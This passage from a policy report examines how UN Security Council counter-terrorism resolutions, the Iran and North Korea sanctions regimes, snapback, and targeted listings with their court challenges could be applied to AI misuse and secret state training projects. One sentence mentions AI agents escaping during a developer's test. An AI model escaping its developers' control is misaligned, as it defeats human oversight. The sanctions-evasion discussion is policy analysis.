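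Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who later held the same post, made a similar complaint about resolution 2396. She objected that it required governments to build watch lists and biometric databases whether or not they had privacy laws or independent courts, and that it did not define who could properly be called a terrorist. Kimari, Alexion and Homstad (2026) argue in *What's Next After UN Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform* that the General Assembly's latest review of its own counter-terrorism strategy again left human rights protections weak.

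Defenders of the system point out that since 2003 the Council has repeatedly told states that their measures must comply with international law, including human rights law. Resolution 2396 does so in its paragraphs on passenger records and biometrics, and CTED employs human rights specialists. Defenders can also argue that the Council would have waited indefinitely for a definition of terrorism. States have been negotiating a general treaty on terrorism in the General Assembly since the 1990s and still disagree about how it should treat national liberation movements and armed forces.

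The second reply fairly explains why the Council left the word open in 2001. The first is less convincing, because a government can obey a specific order to create crimes and databases while ignoring a general reminder about rights, and the Committee has no penalty for this. The resolution cannot fairly be blamed for repression in states that jailed dissidents long before 2001, but it gave them a respectable reason for it, and the Committee asked them whether their laws were strong enough.

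The same thing could happen with AI if the Council ordered states to stop "terrorist use of AI" and said no more. Some governments would treat the order as permission to read citizens' conversations with chatbots or to ban tools that help people get around censorship. Russia's representative told the Council in August 2026 that it was a "dangerous fallacy" to see extremism as a threat only when it is violent. To prevent such abuse, a resolution would have to name the prohibited conduct, such as using a model to plan an attack on civilians, and not prohibit opinions.

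### Using the existing machinery on AI misuse

Resolution 1373 applies regardless of the technology involved, so some of its duties already apply to AI companies through their governments. Suppose an AI company notices that a customer abroad is using its model to plan a bombing, and tells the police in its own country. Its government then has a binding duty to take steps to prevent the attack, including by warning the other state. In effect, this is a narrow rule on reporting AI incidents, because it binds the government once it knows but leaves open whether the company has to tell anyone.

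The ban on supplying terrorists with economic resources might reach further. The Council has confirmed that its separate asset freeze on listed members of Al-Qaida and ISIL covers resources used for internet hosting. Access to an AI model is similar to hosting, so a company that knowingly served ISIL would be taking a serious legal risk. The ban is harder to apply in the usual case, where a terrorist opens an account under a false name, because the resolution does not say how carefully a company must check who its customers are.

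The Committee could fill some of this gap without a new resolution. If all fifteen members agreed, it could issue non-binding guiding principles on AI that recommend customer checks, channels for reporting threats and limits on what police may demand. CTED could add questions on AI to its survey, then ask on its visits whether the police have anyone who can handle a report from an AI company. A visit to a country with large AI developers would be the most useful, but that country's government would have to invite CTED.

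The counter-terrorism resolutions do not cover some other cases. A gang that uses AI to extort money from hospitals usually has no political aim, and resolution 1373 only "notes with concern" the links between terrorism and organised crime. A developer whose AI agents escape during a test has not intended to terrorise anyone. The resolution also does not stop a government from training a dangerous model in its own data centre, as long as it does not make the model available to terrorists.

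## Sanctions on a state's AI programme: the Iran and North Korea models

If a government ran a dangerous AI project, the Council would have to put pressure on that state. The closest precedents are its sanctions over the nuclear programmes of North Korea, first imposed in October 2006, and Iran, first imposed that December. The Council tightened both in stages. By the end of 2017 it had banned most of North Korea's exports. It never went as far with Iran, and it lifted most of those sanctions in January 2016 under a nuclear deal. They returned in September 2025 through a procedure that no permanent member could veto.

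### How the Council builds a sanctions regime

In 2006 Iran was enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that splits most easily. Uranium enriched to about 4 per cent fuels power stations, and at about 90 per cent it can make a bomb. On 31 July the Council, acting under Article 40, demanded that Iran suspend enrichment by the end of August. It threatened measures under Article 41 but imposed none, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. Iran kept enriching, and in December the Council adopted its first sanctions on Iran in resolution 1737.

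Resolution 1737 obliged all states to stop supplying Iran with listed nuclear and missile goods. Most of the list came from control lists that exporting states already shared. States also had to block any unlisted item they judged would help Iran enrich uranium. The Council exempted equipment for light-water reactors, a type poorly suited to making bomb material. Russia was building one for Iran at Bushehr, so the exemption protected a civilian project and made it easier for Russia to vote in favour.

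**Knowledge.** The Council also called on states to prevent the specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help the programme. It went further with North Korea in 2016, when it ordered states to prevent such teaching in fields including "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". Teaching a North Korean student to train large AI models may therefore already be illegal. Later that year the Council made states suspend most scientific cooperation with people who represented the North Korean government.

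In 2008 the Council called on states with reasonable grounds for suspicion to inspect the cargo of two Iranian carriers, and required them to report each inspection within five working days. It again set stricter rules for North Korea, requiring states to inspect suspicious cargo from 2013 and, from 2016, all cargo going to or from the country.

The sanctions on Iran required states to freeze the funds of listed people and companies. Whether those listed had a right to a hearing later became a separate issue. In 2007 the Council also called on governments and international lenders not to make new loans to Iran's government, except for humanitarian or development purposes. Resolution 1929 of June 2010 added dozens of companies to the list, 15 of them linked to the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It also banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran and created a panel of eight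 experts to investigate violations. Brazil and Turkey voted against the resolution.

The Council stopped there with Iran and never banned its oil exports, but it went on to sanction whole sectors of North Korea's economy. The *2018 Defense White Paper* of South Korea's Ministry of National Defense pairs the early North Korea resolutions with the tests that prompted them, and the later resolutions were also responses to tests.

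| Resolution | Trigger | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods; asset freezes and travel bans |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test | Ban on nearly all arms trade; limits on finance for weapons programmes; panel of experts |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test | Duty to inspect suspicious cargo; limits on bulk cash |
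| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo; limits on coal and iron exports; ban on most aviation fuel |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | Annual cap on coal exports; suspension of scientific cooperation |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Intercontinental missile tests | Full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; cap of 2 million barrels a year on refined fuel imports |
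| 2397 (December 2017) | Intercontinental missile test | Refined fuel cap cut to 500,000 barrels a year; crude oil capped at 4 million; ban on importing machinery, vehicles and metals |

Resolution 2397 also required states to send North Korean workers home within two years. By this point the Council was trying to cut off North Korea's income and fuel, as well as its supply of weapons parts.

The fuel caps allowed some trade to continue, but enforcing them required a count of the barrels sold. States reported their sales to the sanctions committee, which consists of all fifteen Council members and runs the regime. The committee's secretary warned all states as the total approached the limit. Smugglers evaded the count by moving fuel between ships at sea.

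### Snapback, step by step

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, without facing a Russian or Chinese veto. In resolution 2231, the Council therefore agreed to a procedure, known as snapback, that works as follows:

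1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt the draft, all six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

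A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to prevent their return. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, point out that the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief would also fail if it got fewer than nine votes, which gave the elected members some influence. The procedure was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

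The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members objected, most of them because the United States was no longer a party to the deal, and the Council's president took no action.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their own notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Four votes were too few to adopt the draft, even if no member had held a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal's timetable by six months, but that draft failed by the same margin, according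 to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (midnight GMT).

Russia's representative had told the Council the day before that "there will be no snapback". Russia and China argue that the Europeans skipped a required step, the deal's own 35-day dispute process. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported the argument that a state may trigger snapback only after this process has failed. Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification. Sievers and Daws also record that the three governments had referred Iran to the dispute process in January 2020, and that the parties then extended the time limit without setting a new one.

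The wording of resolution 2231 favours the Europeans on this point. Russia's other complaint, that they were "chronic violators" of the deal, is stronger. In 2023 they kept sanctions related to Iran's missiles that the deal required them to lift. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice wrote that a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. The Europeans can answer that Iran had already broken the deal's nuclear limits. No court has ruled on these arguments.

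### Iran sanctions without monitors

The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that UN staff treated the sanctions as restored and put the old sanctions list back online. But the restored regime needed a committee chair and a panel of experts, and Russia and China refused to join the consensus that Council members must reach to appoint them. The panel had a mandate for a year but never had any members, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

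The dispute spread to other business. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told the Council that it and China had blocked the programme of work for March 2026 to keep the committee out of that programme. In June the two countries tried to stop a meeting on the subject but lost the procedural vote 11 to 2. Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions until members settled their differences.

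On 9 September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days later Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the Iran sanctions panel's mandate. The sanctions committee still formally exists because, unlike the panel, it has no fixed term. The United States said it would concentrate on finding a chair for the committee and updating the list of people and companies under sanctions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). It was also seeking a new monitoring body involving several countries, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

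In late 2026 Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly that the UN sanctions on Iran were "binding on every Member State", according to Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Two permanent members of the Security Council, Russia and China, nonetheless acted as if the sanctions did not exist. The American government has accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of resolution 1929, according to VOA. Snapback prevented a veto on restoring the sanctions, but it did not make Russia and China carry them out or provide for monitoring.

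### The end of the North Korea panel

The North Korea sanctions lost their monitors in 2024. A panel of experts, created in 2009, had tracked ships, examined seized goods and named companies that broke the sanctions. On 28 March 2024 thirteen Council members voted to extend its mandate and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to need renewal every year. The panel had also begun investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, which gave Russia a strong motive to close it. The mandate ran out on 30 April, but the sanctions have no end date and remain in force.

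In October 2024 eleven countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It has published two reports (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The first, in May 2025, said North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops (summarised in Euromaidan Press, *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*). A UN panel would have struggled to publish this if Russia had objected.

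The team has less authority than the panel had, which gives governments an easy excuse to ignore its findings. All its members are American allies or close partners. North Korea calls the team illegal, and some Council members doubt its standing. Security Council Report suggests that the team admit more countries and explain how it works.

A similar team might work better for AI because suppliers' sales records would show who had bought what. The existing team includes the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which between them are home to Nvidia, ASML, other leading toolmakers and the producers of most of the specialised memory. A team for AI would still need Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

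### What the sanctions achieved

Between 2006 and 2017, North Korea carried out six nuclear tests and fired more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. In April 2026, the head of the IAEA put its arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads and reported the likely construction of another enrichment plant. The sanctions failed if their aim was to make North Korea give up its weapons.

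The sanctions reduced North Korea's income for a time. China's imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 per cent in 2018, to about 210 million dollars. But trade between the two countries returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2025, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). That level was less than half the 2014 peak. North Korea also found income that customs controls could not stop. The US government says North Korea stole more than 2 billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That is over nine times what China paid for North Korean goods in 2018.

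Iran's record is more mixed. It had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, when the Council first imposed sanctions, and about 19,000 by late 2013. It then accepted limits and, under the 2015 deal, cut the number of working machines to about 5,000. American and European measures against its oil exports and banks probably did more to bring this about than the UN sanctions did. But the UN sanctions helped make those measures possible. *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018) notes that governments rely on UN sanctions to justify their own.

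Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, after the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. By mid-2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Inspectors have been unable to check the stockpile since Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

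The best comparative evidence comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials who studied UN sanctions imposed between 1991 and 2013. They divided each country's case into episodes (56 in one version of the data) and identified the Council's aims in each. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* distinguishes coercing a target to change its behaviour, constraining it by cutting off money or goods, and signalling that it has broken a norm. According to Biersteker and Bergeijk, sanctions succeeded in coercing their targets about 10 per cent of the time and in constraining or signalling about 27 per cent of the time.

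These rates are rough because the researchers had to judge how much UN sanctions contributed to each outcome, when other governments were usually applying pressure too. The data also end before the broadest North Korea sanctions and the 2015 deal with Iran. And the Council tends to impose sanctions after easier methods have failed, so its targets tend to be stubborn. Still, sponsors of AI sanctions should plan to slow a project down, without counting on the government to change its mind.

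### From centrifuges to chips

A secret AI project is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant. A plant that can enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year fits in an ordinary industrial building and uses little electricity. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, as much as about 100,000 American homes. But it is harder to tell what a data centre is doing. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can wipe a surface with a cloth and learn from the dust how highly the operators have enriched the uranium. Inspectors have no equally simple test to show whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

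Advanced AI chips are the best target for sanctions because so few companies can make them. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts from A. Q. Khan's network and then learned to build its own machines. A middle power could not do the same with chips, and even China struggles to make enough. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

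American-led export controls, in force since 2022, are one reason for that gap, though China was already behind in chip-making. The controls have also given Chinese developers a reason to switch to local suppliers. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said Huawei's chips were already handling a substantial share of the traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A UN embargo would therefore need China's cooperation as a supplier as well as its vote.

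Smuggling would also weaken an embargo. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but told the US Senate in December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News.

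A middle power would find smuggling in chips harder than China does. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by relabelling them with a false brand name. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. A government that needed 100,000 would have to run about twenty networks of that size undetected.

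**Chip-making tools** matter mainly if the target state already has a chip industry, because building one takes many years. An embargo against such a state would also have to cover spare parts and visits by service engineers, because the most advanced machines need constant maintenance.

**Cloud access** has no close parallel in the nuclear sanctions. A state under a chip embargo could rent computing power in another country without importing any chips, so the Council would have to ban cloud services as well as chip sales. Providers might miss a customer who split a large order among many front companies. North Korea's IT workers already earn money abroad for the government despite the sanctions, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, and a similar network could open cloud accounts.

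Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines and buyers wait years for delivery, which makes power equipment an attractive target for sanctions. But a general ban would mostly hurt civilians, because hospitals and water systems need the same turbines and transformers, and a determined government could take electricity from its own cities to supply a data centre. A ban on equipment for one identified site would do less harm, though the government could evade it by having the equipment delivered elsewhere and then moved to the site.

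**Skilled staff** are scarce, since only a few companies have trained frontier models. The Council could order states to stop their nationals and residents from working for a particular project. A ban on teaching AI to the target state's nationals would be a poor substitute, because much AI research is public and the ban would penalise people with no connection to the project. The Netherlands used resolution 1737 to exclude Iranians from certain university courses, and in 2012 its supreme court found the rule discriminatory.

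Civilian use is the greatest difficulty with all of these measures. Few businesses need an enrichment plant, but banks, universities and film studios all buy AI chips. The Council could adapt the caps on North Korea's fuel imports, letting a state buy a fixed number of chips each year for declared civilian uses while the committee keeps count. The limit would have to account for chips already in the country, because a government could seize those from its own companies.

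In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Council encouraged nuclear exporters to make buyers agree to return equipment if they broke their inspection duties, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Chip exporters could write a similar condition into their contracts. A hostile government is unlikely to return its chips, so exporters might also want chips that stop working unless the seller renews a licence.

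### A sanctions package for a secret training project

Suppose a middle power with plenty of natural gas and no chip industry is secretly building a data centre for 100,000 advanced chips. A former engineer reveals that trading companies have already delivered 60,000 of them and that a 90-day training run will begin in two months. The government says the building is for weather research and refuses to admit outside experts. Suppose also that no permanent member protects the state.

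The Council could follow its approach to Iran in 2006 and begin with a demand alone. But almost five months passed between that demand and the first sanctions, and this training run would be nearly over by then. It would do better to put the demand and the sanctions in one resolution, as it did with North Korea. Acting under Article 41, it could decide that:

- the government must halt work at the site, declare every advanced chip it holds and admit experts within 14 days;
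- all states must stop sales to the country of advanced chips, their memory and spare parts, except under a civilian quota;
- all states must prevent cloud companies from renting the government or its agents more than a set amount of computing power;
- all states must prevent their nationals and residents from working on the project;
- all states must inspect suspicious cargo bound for the country and seize any banned chips;
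- all states must freeze the assets of the trading companies that bought the chips.

These measures would slow the project but not stop it. With 60,000 chips instead of 100,000, a run planned for 90 days would take about 150. Breakdowns would add little delay. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) recorded 220 interruptions caused by faulty chips or their memory in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips a year.

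If the Council had acted earlier, when only 10,000 chips had been delivered, the same run would take 900 days, and other governments would have more than two years to negotiate or prepare. The Council would therefore need to act on evidence of purchases and construction, long before anyone could prove what the model could do. Governments would find that evidence easier to dispute, because a half-built data centre looks much the same whatever its purpose.

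The Council would also need to offer the government something in return for complying. The deal with Iran worked for a few years because Iran got relief in return for limits that inspectors could check. Here the Council could suspend the embargo if the government opened the site to monitors and used it only for agreed civilian work. A snapback clause would allow the embargo to be restored if the government broke those terms, but the drafters should change three things in the 2015 version. They should shorten the 30-day wait before sanctions return, since a third of the training run could take place during it. They should specify whether a state must complete any dispute process before triggering snapback, and set a deadline for that process. They should also keep the panel of experts in place for as long as the embargo or its suspension lasts.

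The drafters could also make it harder for one member to keep the panel empty. Sievers and Daws describe how some sanctions committees have used "negative consensus", in which a proposal passes unless every member agrees to reject it. Under that rule, the experts the Secretary-General proposed for Iran would have started work. Russia and China might well refuse to accept either snapback or this rule again after what happened in 2025.

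If the government finished its training run despite the sanctions, the embargo could still limit how many copies of the model the government could run at once, but it could not take back the weights or stop the government from giving them to someone with more chips.

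## Sanctions on AI companies and individuals, and their right to a hearing

An embargo on a country works only if someone stops the brokers, banks and laboratories that help the country evade it. The Security Council does this by adding their names to a sanctions list. States must then usually freeze the assets of listed people and companies, and refuse entry to the people. A listing can take effect within about two weeks, before the target knows it has been proposed. European courts have objected to this procedure since 2008, and a well-advised AI company would rely on their judgments to challenge a listing.

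Most of the law in this area comes from one sanctions list. In resolution 1267 of 15 October 1999, the Council froze the funds of the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, for sheltering Osama bin Laden. It added bin Laden and his associates in December 2000, and in January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power, it extended the measures to Al-Qaida's supporters anywhere in the world. It gave the Taliban a separate list in 2011 and widened the Al-Qaida list in 2015 to cover ISIL (UN Security Council, 2024). Measures meant to put pressure on one regime had become a worldwide list of private people and organisations with no end date. Sanctions on one country's AI programme could grow in the same way.

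### From proposal to freeze

Any UN member may propose a name to the sanctions committee. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), the proposing state must submit a statement of case explaining how the target meets the criteria for sanctions and what kind of evidence supports this, such as intelligence or court records. The target need not have been charged with a crime, because the guidelines treat sanctions as preventive. The proposing state may mark parts of the statement as confidential and keep its identity secret.

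The criteria for sanctions are broad. The UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2024), the draft that became resolution 2734, covers anyone who finances, plans, arms or recruits for ISIL or Al-Qaida, or is "otherwise supporting" them. It also covers any firm these supporters own or control.

The committee's chair sends the proposal to all fifteen members, who normally have ten working days to object. If no member objects or asks for more time, the proposal is approved. A member can get more time by placing a hold, which can last six months, or nine in extraordinary circumstances. When the hold ends, the committee treats the proposal as approved unless a member objects outright. A single objection blocks the proposal, though a committee member can then take the matter to the full Council.

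On the day of the listing, the committee publishes a summary of its reasons. When it added Sami Jasim Muhammad Jaata al-Jaburi on 26 March 2026, the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) also gave his name in its original script, which helps banks match it to their customers. Within three working days, the UN tells the states where the target lives or holds nationality, and they must try to inform the target. The committee deliberately does not warn targets in advance, because they could then move their money.

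Governments then carry out the freeze through national or EU law. They must block the target's funds and other economic resources, and stop anyone on their territory from providing more. A government may release money for basic expenses such as food, rent, medicine, taxes, utility bills and legal fees if it notifies the committee and the committee does not refuse within three working days. Any other spending needs the committee's approval.

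Every year a team of UN experts gives the committee the names that the committee has not reviewed for at least three years, and those of people reported dead and firms that have closed. States can request a delisting at any time. On 21 May 2026 the committee removed seven entries (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries*, 2026). One was for Majeed Abdul Chaudhry, a Pakistani nuclear engineer listed in December 2001 after he and a colleague met bin Laden. The committee has therefore long been willing to list people for the technical knowledge they might pass on.

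### The Kadi cases

For the first decade, people on the list could not see the evidence against them, and no court or independent official would hear their case. They could not sue the UN, which is immune from national courts, so they sued the authorities that had frozen their assets.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had helped found a charity that the US government accused of supporting Al-Qaida. The committee listed him on 17 October 2001, and two days later the European Commission added him to the EU regulation that froze assets. Kadi denied the accusation, and in December he asked the EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, to annul the regulation as it applied to him.

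The General Court rejected Kadi's challenge in September 2005. It reasoned that EU states had to put their obligations to the Security Council above those under any other treaty, including the EU's own, and that the EU had no discretion over whom to list. Reviewing the regulation would therefore mean reviewing the Security Council's decision, which the judges thought they had no power to do except to check whether it violated peremptory norms. They found that it did not. The freeze was temporary and left Kadi money for basic expenses, and his government could ask the committee to remove him from the list. The judges accepted that he had no court to turn to, but held that the aim of protecting international peace justified this.

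On 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment. It said it was reviewing an EU regulation, not a Security Council resolution, and that no international agreement could override the fundamental rights on which the EU's treaties rest. The UN Charter lets states choose how to carry out Security Council decisions, so it does not bar their courts from reviewing the result. The judges also refused to defer to the committee's delisting procedure, which they called "in essence diplomatic and intergovernmental".

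The judges found that the EU had breached Kadi's rights to be heard, to have a court review his case and to enjoy his property. The EU did not have to warn him before freezing his assets, but it should have given him reasons at the time or soon afterwards. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistake.

The Commission sent Kadi the committee's short summary of reasons, considered his reply and listed him again in November 2008. He sued again, and in 2010 the General Court ruled in his favour. The committee delisted him on 5 October 2012, almost eleven years after the original freeze. The EU authorities continued their appeal, which the Court of Justice dismissed on 18 July 2013.

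The 2013 judgment set the standard that EU courts still apply. A listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". The EU authorities must prove at least one reason that justifies the listing by itself, and the target does not have to prove innocence. Judges may read secret evidence without showing all of it to the target. If the authorities produce no evidence, the judges decide without it. In Kadi's case, the judges found one of the five reasons for listing him too vague. The other four were specific enough, but the EU had nothing to support them beyond what the committee had told it.

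As its critics say, the 2008 judgment left EU governments with contradictory duties, because the Charter still obliged them to freeze assets that EU law might oblige them to release. Calling the regulation a purely EU measure does not remove the conflict. But under the 2005 approach, the fifteen governments on the Security Council could have frozen a person's property indefinitely on evidence that no judge would ever see. The 2008 judgment also put pressure on the Council, which created an independent reviewer fifteen months later.

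### Two cases against Switzerland

The European Court of Human Rights, which covers 46 states, including many outside the EU, reached similar results by reading Council resolutions as leaving states some freedom to protect rights. Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. After the committee listed him in 2001, the Swiss travel ban confined him there for years. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in 2005 without finding evidence to support the accusations, but he stayed on the list until 2009. In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the court held that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the ban and should have used it to protect his private and family life, for example by promptly telling the committee that the Swiss investigation had found nothing.

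*Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016) matters more for businesses because one of the applicants was a company, owned by a man the UN had listed as a finance official for Saddam Hussein's secret services. Swiss courts had refused to examine whether the listing was justified before the government confiscated the applicants' assets. The European Court of Human Rights held, by 15 votes to 2, that this denied the applicants a fair hearing. It said that unless the Security Council expressly rules out such review, national courts must be able to check that a listing is not arbitrary.

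### The Ombudsperson

In resolution 1904 of December 2009, the Council created an Ombudsperson to review petitions from people and organisations asking to be removed from the Al-Qaida sanctions list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, questions the petitioner and reports to the sanctions committee. Resolution 1989 of June 2011 made it very hard for the committee to reject the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name. The sanctions now end after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep them or one member refers the case to the full Council.

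The delisting process took almost fourteen months for Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman. His petition went to the committee on 28 December 2023. The Ombudsperson finished gathering information six months later, submitted a report in October 2024 and presented it on 23 December. Dumont was delisted 60 days later.

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025, of which 105 had completed the procedure, according to its *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). Of those 105, 33 failed and 72 succeeded, removing 67 people and 28 organisations from the list. Organisations had filed only six petitions on their own.

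The Ombudsperson judges whether a listing is justified now, and some petitioners had left Al-Qaida, so a success rate of almost 70 per cent does not mean that most listings were wrong from the start. The rate has also fallen, perhaps because the people with the strongest cases applied first. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) had counted 65 successes and 23 failures in completed cases, so only 7 of the next 17 petitions succeeded.

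The office is fragile, however. The Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, works under consultancy contracts that depend on budget approval, and in March 2025 he announced he would resign effective 1 October. In one recent case he canceled interviews because the UN had no money for travel, and the committee gave him two more months. Governments do not have to share their evidence with him. His reports are confidential, and a petitioner who wins gets no compensation.

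### The other lists

People on the UN's other lists have no Ombudsperson. Since 2006 they have been able to apply to a "focal point", an office in the UN Secretariat that originally did little more than pass requests between petitioners, governments and committees.

The Council accepted an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list largely because European courts were about to make that list unenforceable in Europe. The other lists have faced fewer lawsuits. Governments also like to keep control of delisting when negotiating with the target. After the Council split the Taliban and Al-Qaida into separate lists in 2011, people on the Taliban list could no longer petition the Ombudsperson, and governments could offer them delisting as part of peace talks.

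In 2024 Malta and the United States drafted a reform of the focal point for delisting (Security Council Report, *Sanctions*, 2024). The Council adopted it unanimously on 19 July as resolution 2744 (United Nations, *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting*, 2024). A new focal point gathers information, deals directly with the petitioner and reports to the committee. But the resolution does not include the 60-day rule, so a single government can still keep a name on the list by refusing to agree. The new procedures were to begin only once the Secretary-General had appointed someone to the post (United Nations delisting page).

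The Ombudsperson gives an innocent person a real chance of getting off the Al-Qaida list, although the Court of Justice said in 2013 that even the improved procedure did not amount to effective judicial protection. The focal point is much weaker. A new AI sanctions committee would probably use the focal point unless the Council gave the committee an Ombudsperson.

### Writing criteria for a laboratory and a chip broker

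Suppose the Council has banned a secret training project in a middle power, like the one in the embargo example. A private laboratory runs the project and also sells AI services in Europe through a subsidiary in Dublin. It bought its chips through a broker in a third country. The Council creates a sanctions committee and gives it this criterion:

> "*Decides* that the Committee may list any person or entity that carries out a training run prohibited by this resolution, or that supplies chips, computing power or funds for one while knowing, or having good reason to know, its purpose."

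This criterion covers conduct that a committee can check. A broader criterion, such as "developing AI that threatens international security", would give a judge little to test. The words "good reason to know" are meant to cover brokers who deliberately avoid asking questions.

The evidence against the broker would mostly be documents, such as invoices, customs records, payment records and the serial numbers of chips it had sold under a false label. The proposing state could publish many of these without exposing a spy. Its evidence against the laboratory might include satellite images, records of chip deliveries, measurements of electricity use and the testimony of a former engineer. If the ban depends on the size of a training run, the state would not need to prove what the model can do. But it might have to conceal the engineer's identity, and someone outside government would need to check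 the engineer's testimony.

An AI sanctions committee should not copy the rule that lets a state propose a target anonymously. That state might be home to the targeted laboratory's main competitor, and both the target and the other committee members should know if it is.

### What a freeze would do

A freeze would probably put the broker out of business, because the broker could no longer use its bank accounts or pay suppliers. The laboratory's position would be more complicated.

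A German hospital using the laboratory's model would have to stop paying for it, except perhaps into a frozen account, which Council rules allow. It would probably lose the service too, because EU sanctions law forbids a listed company from using its assets to earn money. Cloud companies would have to stop hosting the laboratory, just as they may not host ISIL or Al-Qaida, and customers might then be unable to recover their data. The Council should therefore give customers a short period, perhaps 30 days, to retrieve their data and move to another provider.

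The laboratory's staff would keep access to their own bank accounts, but their employer could not pay them without an exemption. The standard list of basic expenses does not mention wages, though governments could argue that it is only a list of examples. An exemption for the security team's wages would be especially important, because unguarded model weights would be much easier to steal. The exemption for utility bills suits a family that needs heating, but it is dangerous here because a laboratory could ask to use it to power a data centre. The drafters should limit this exemption to offices, cooling and security.

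None of this would necessarily end the training run. If the data centre is in the laboratory's home country, the government there could breach the sanctions and pay the bills. The freeze would work best against a laboratory that depended on foreign banks, customers or cloud services.

### The laboratory goes to court

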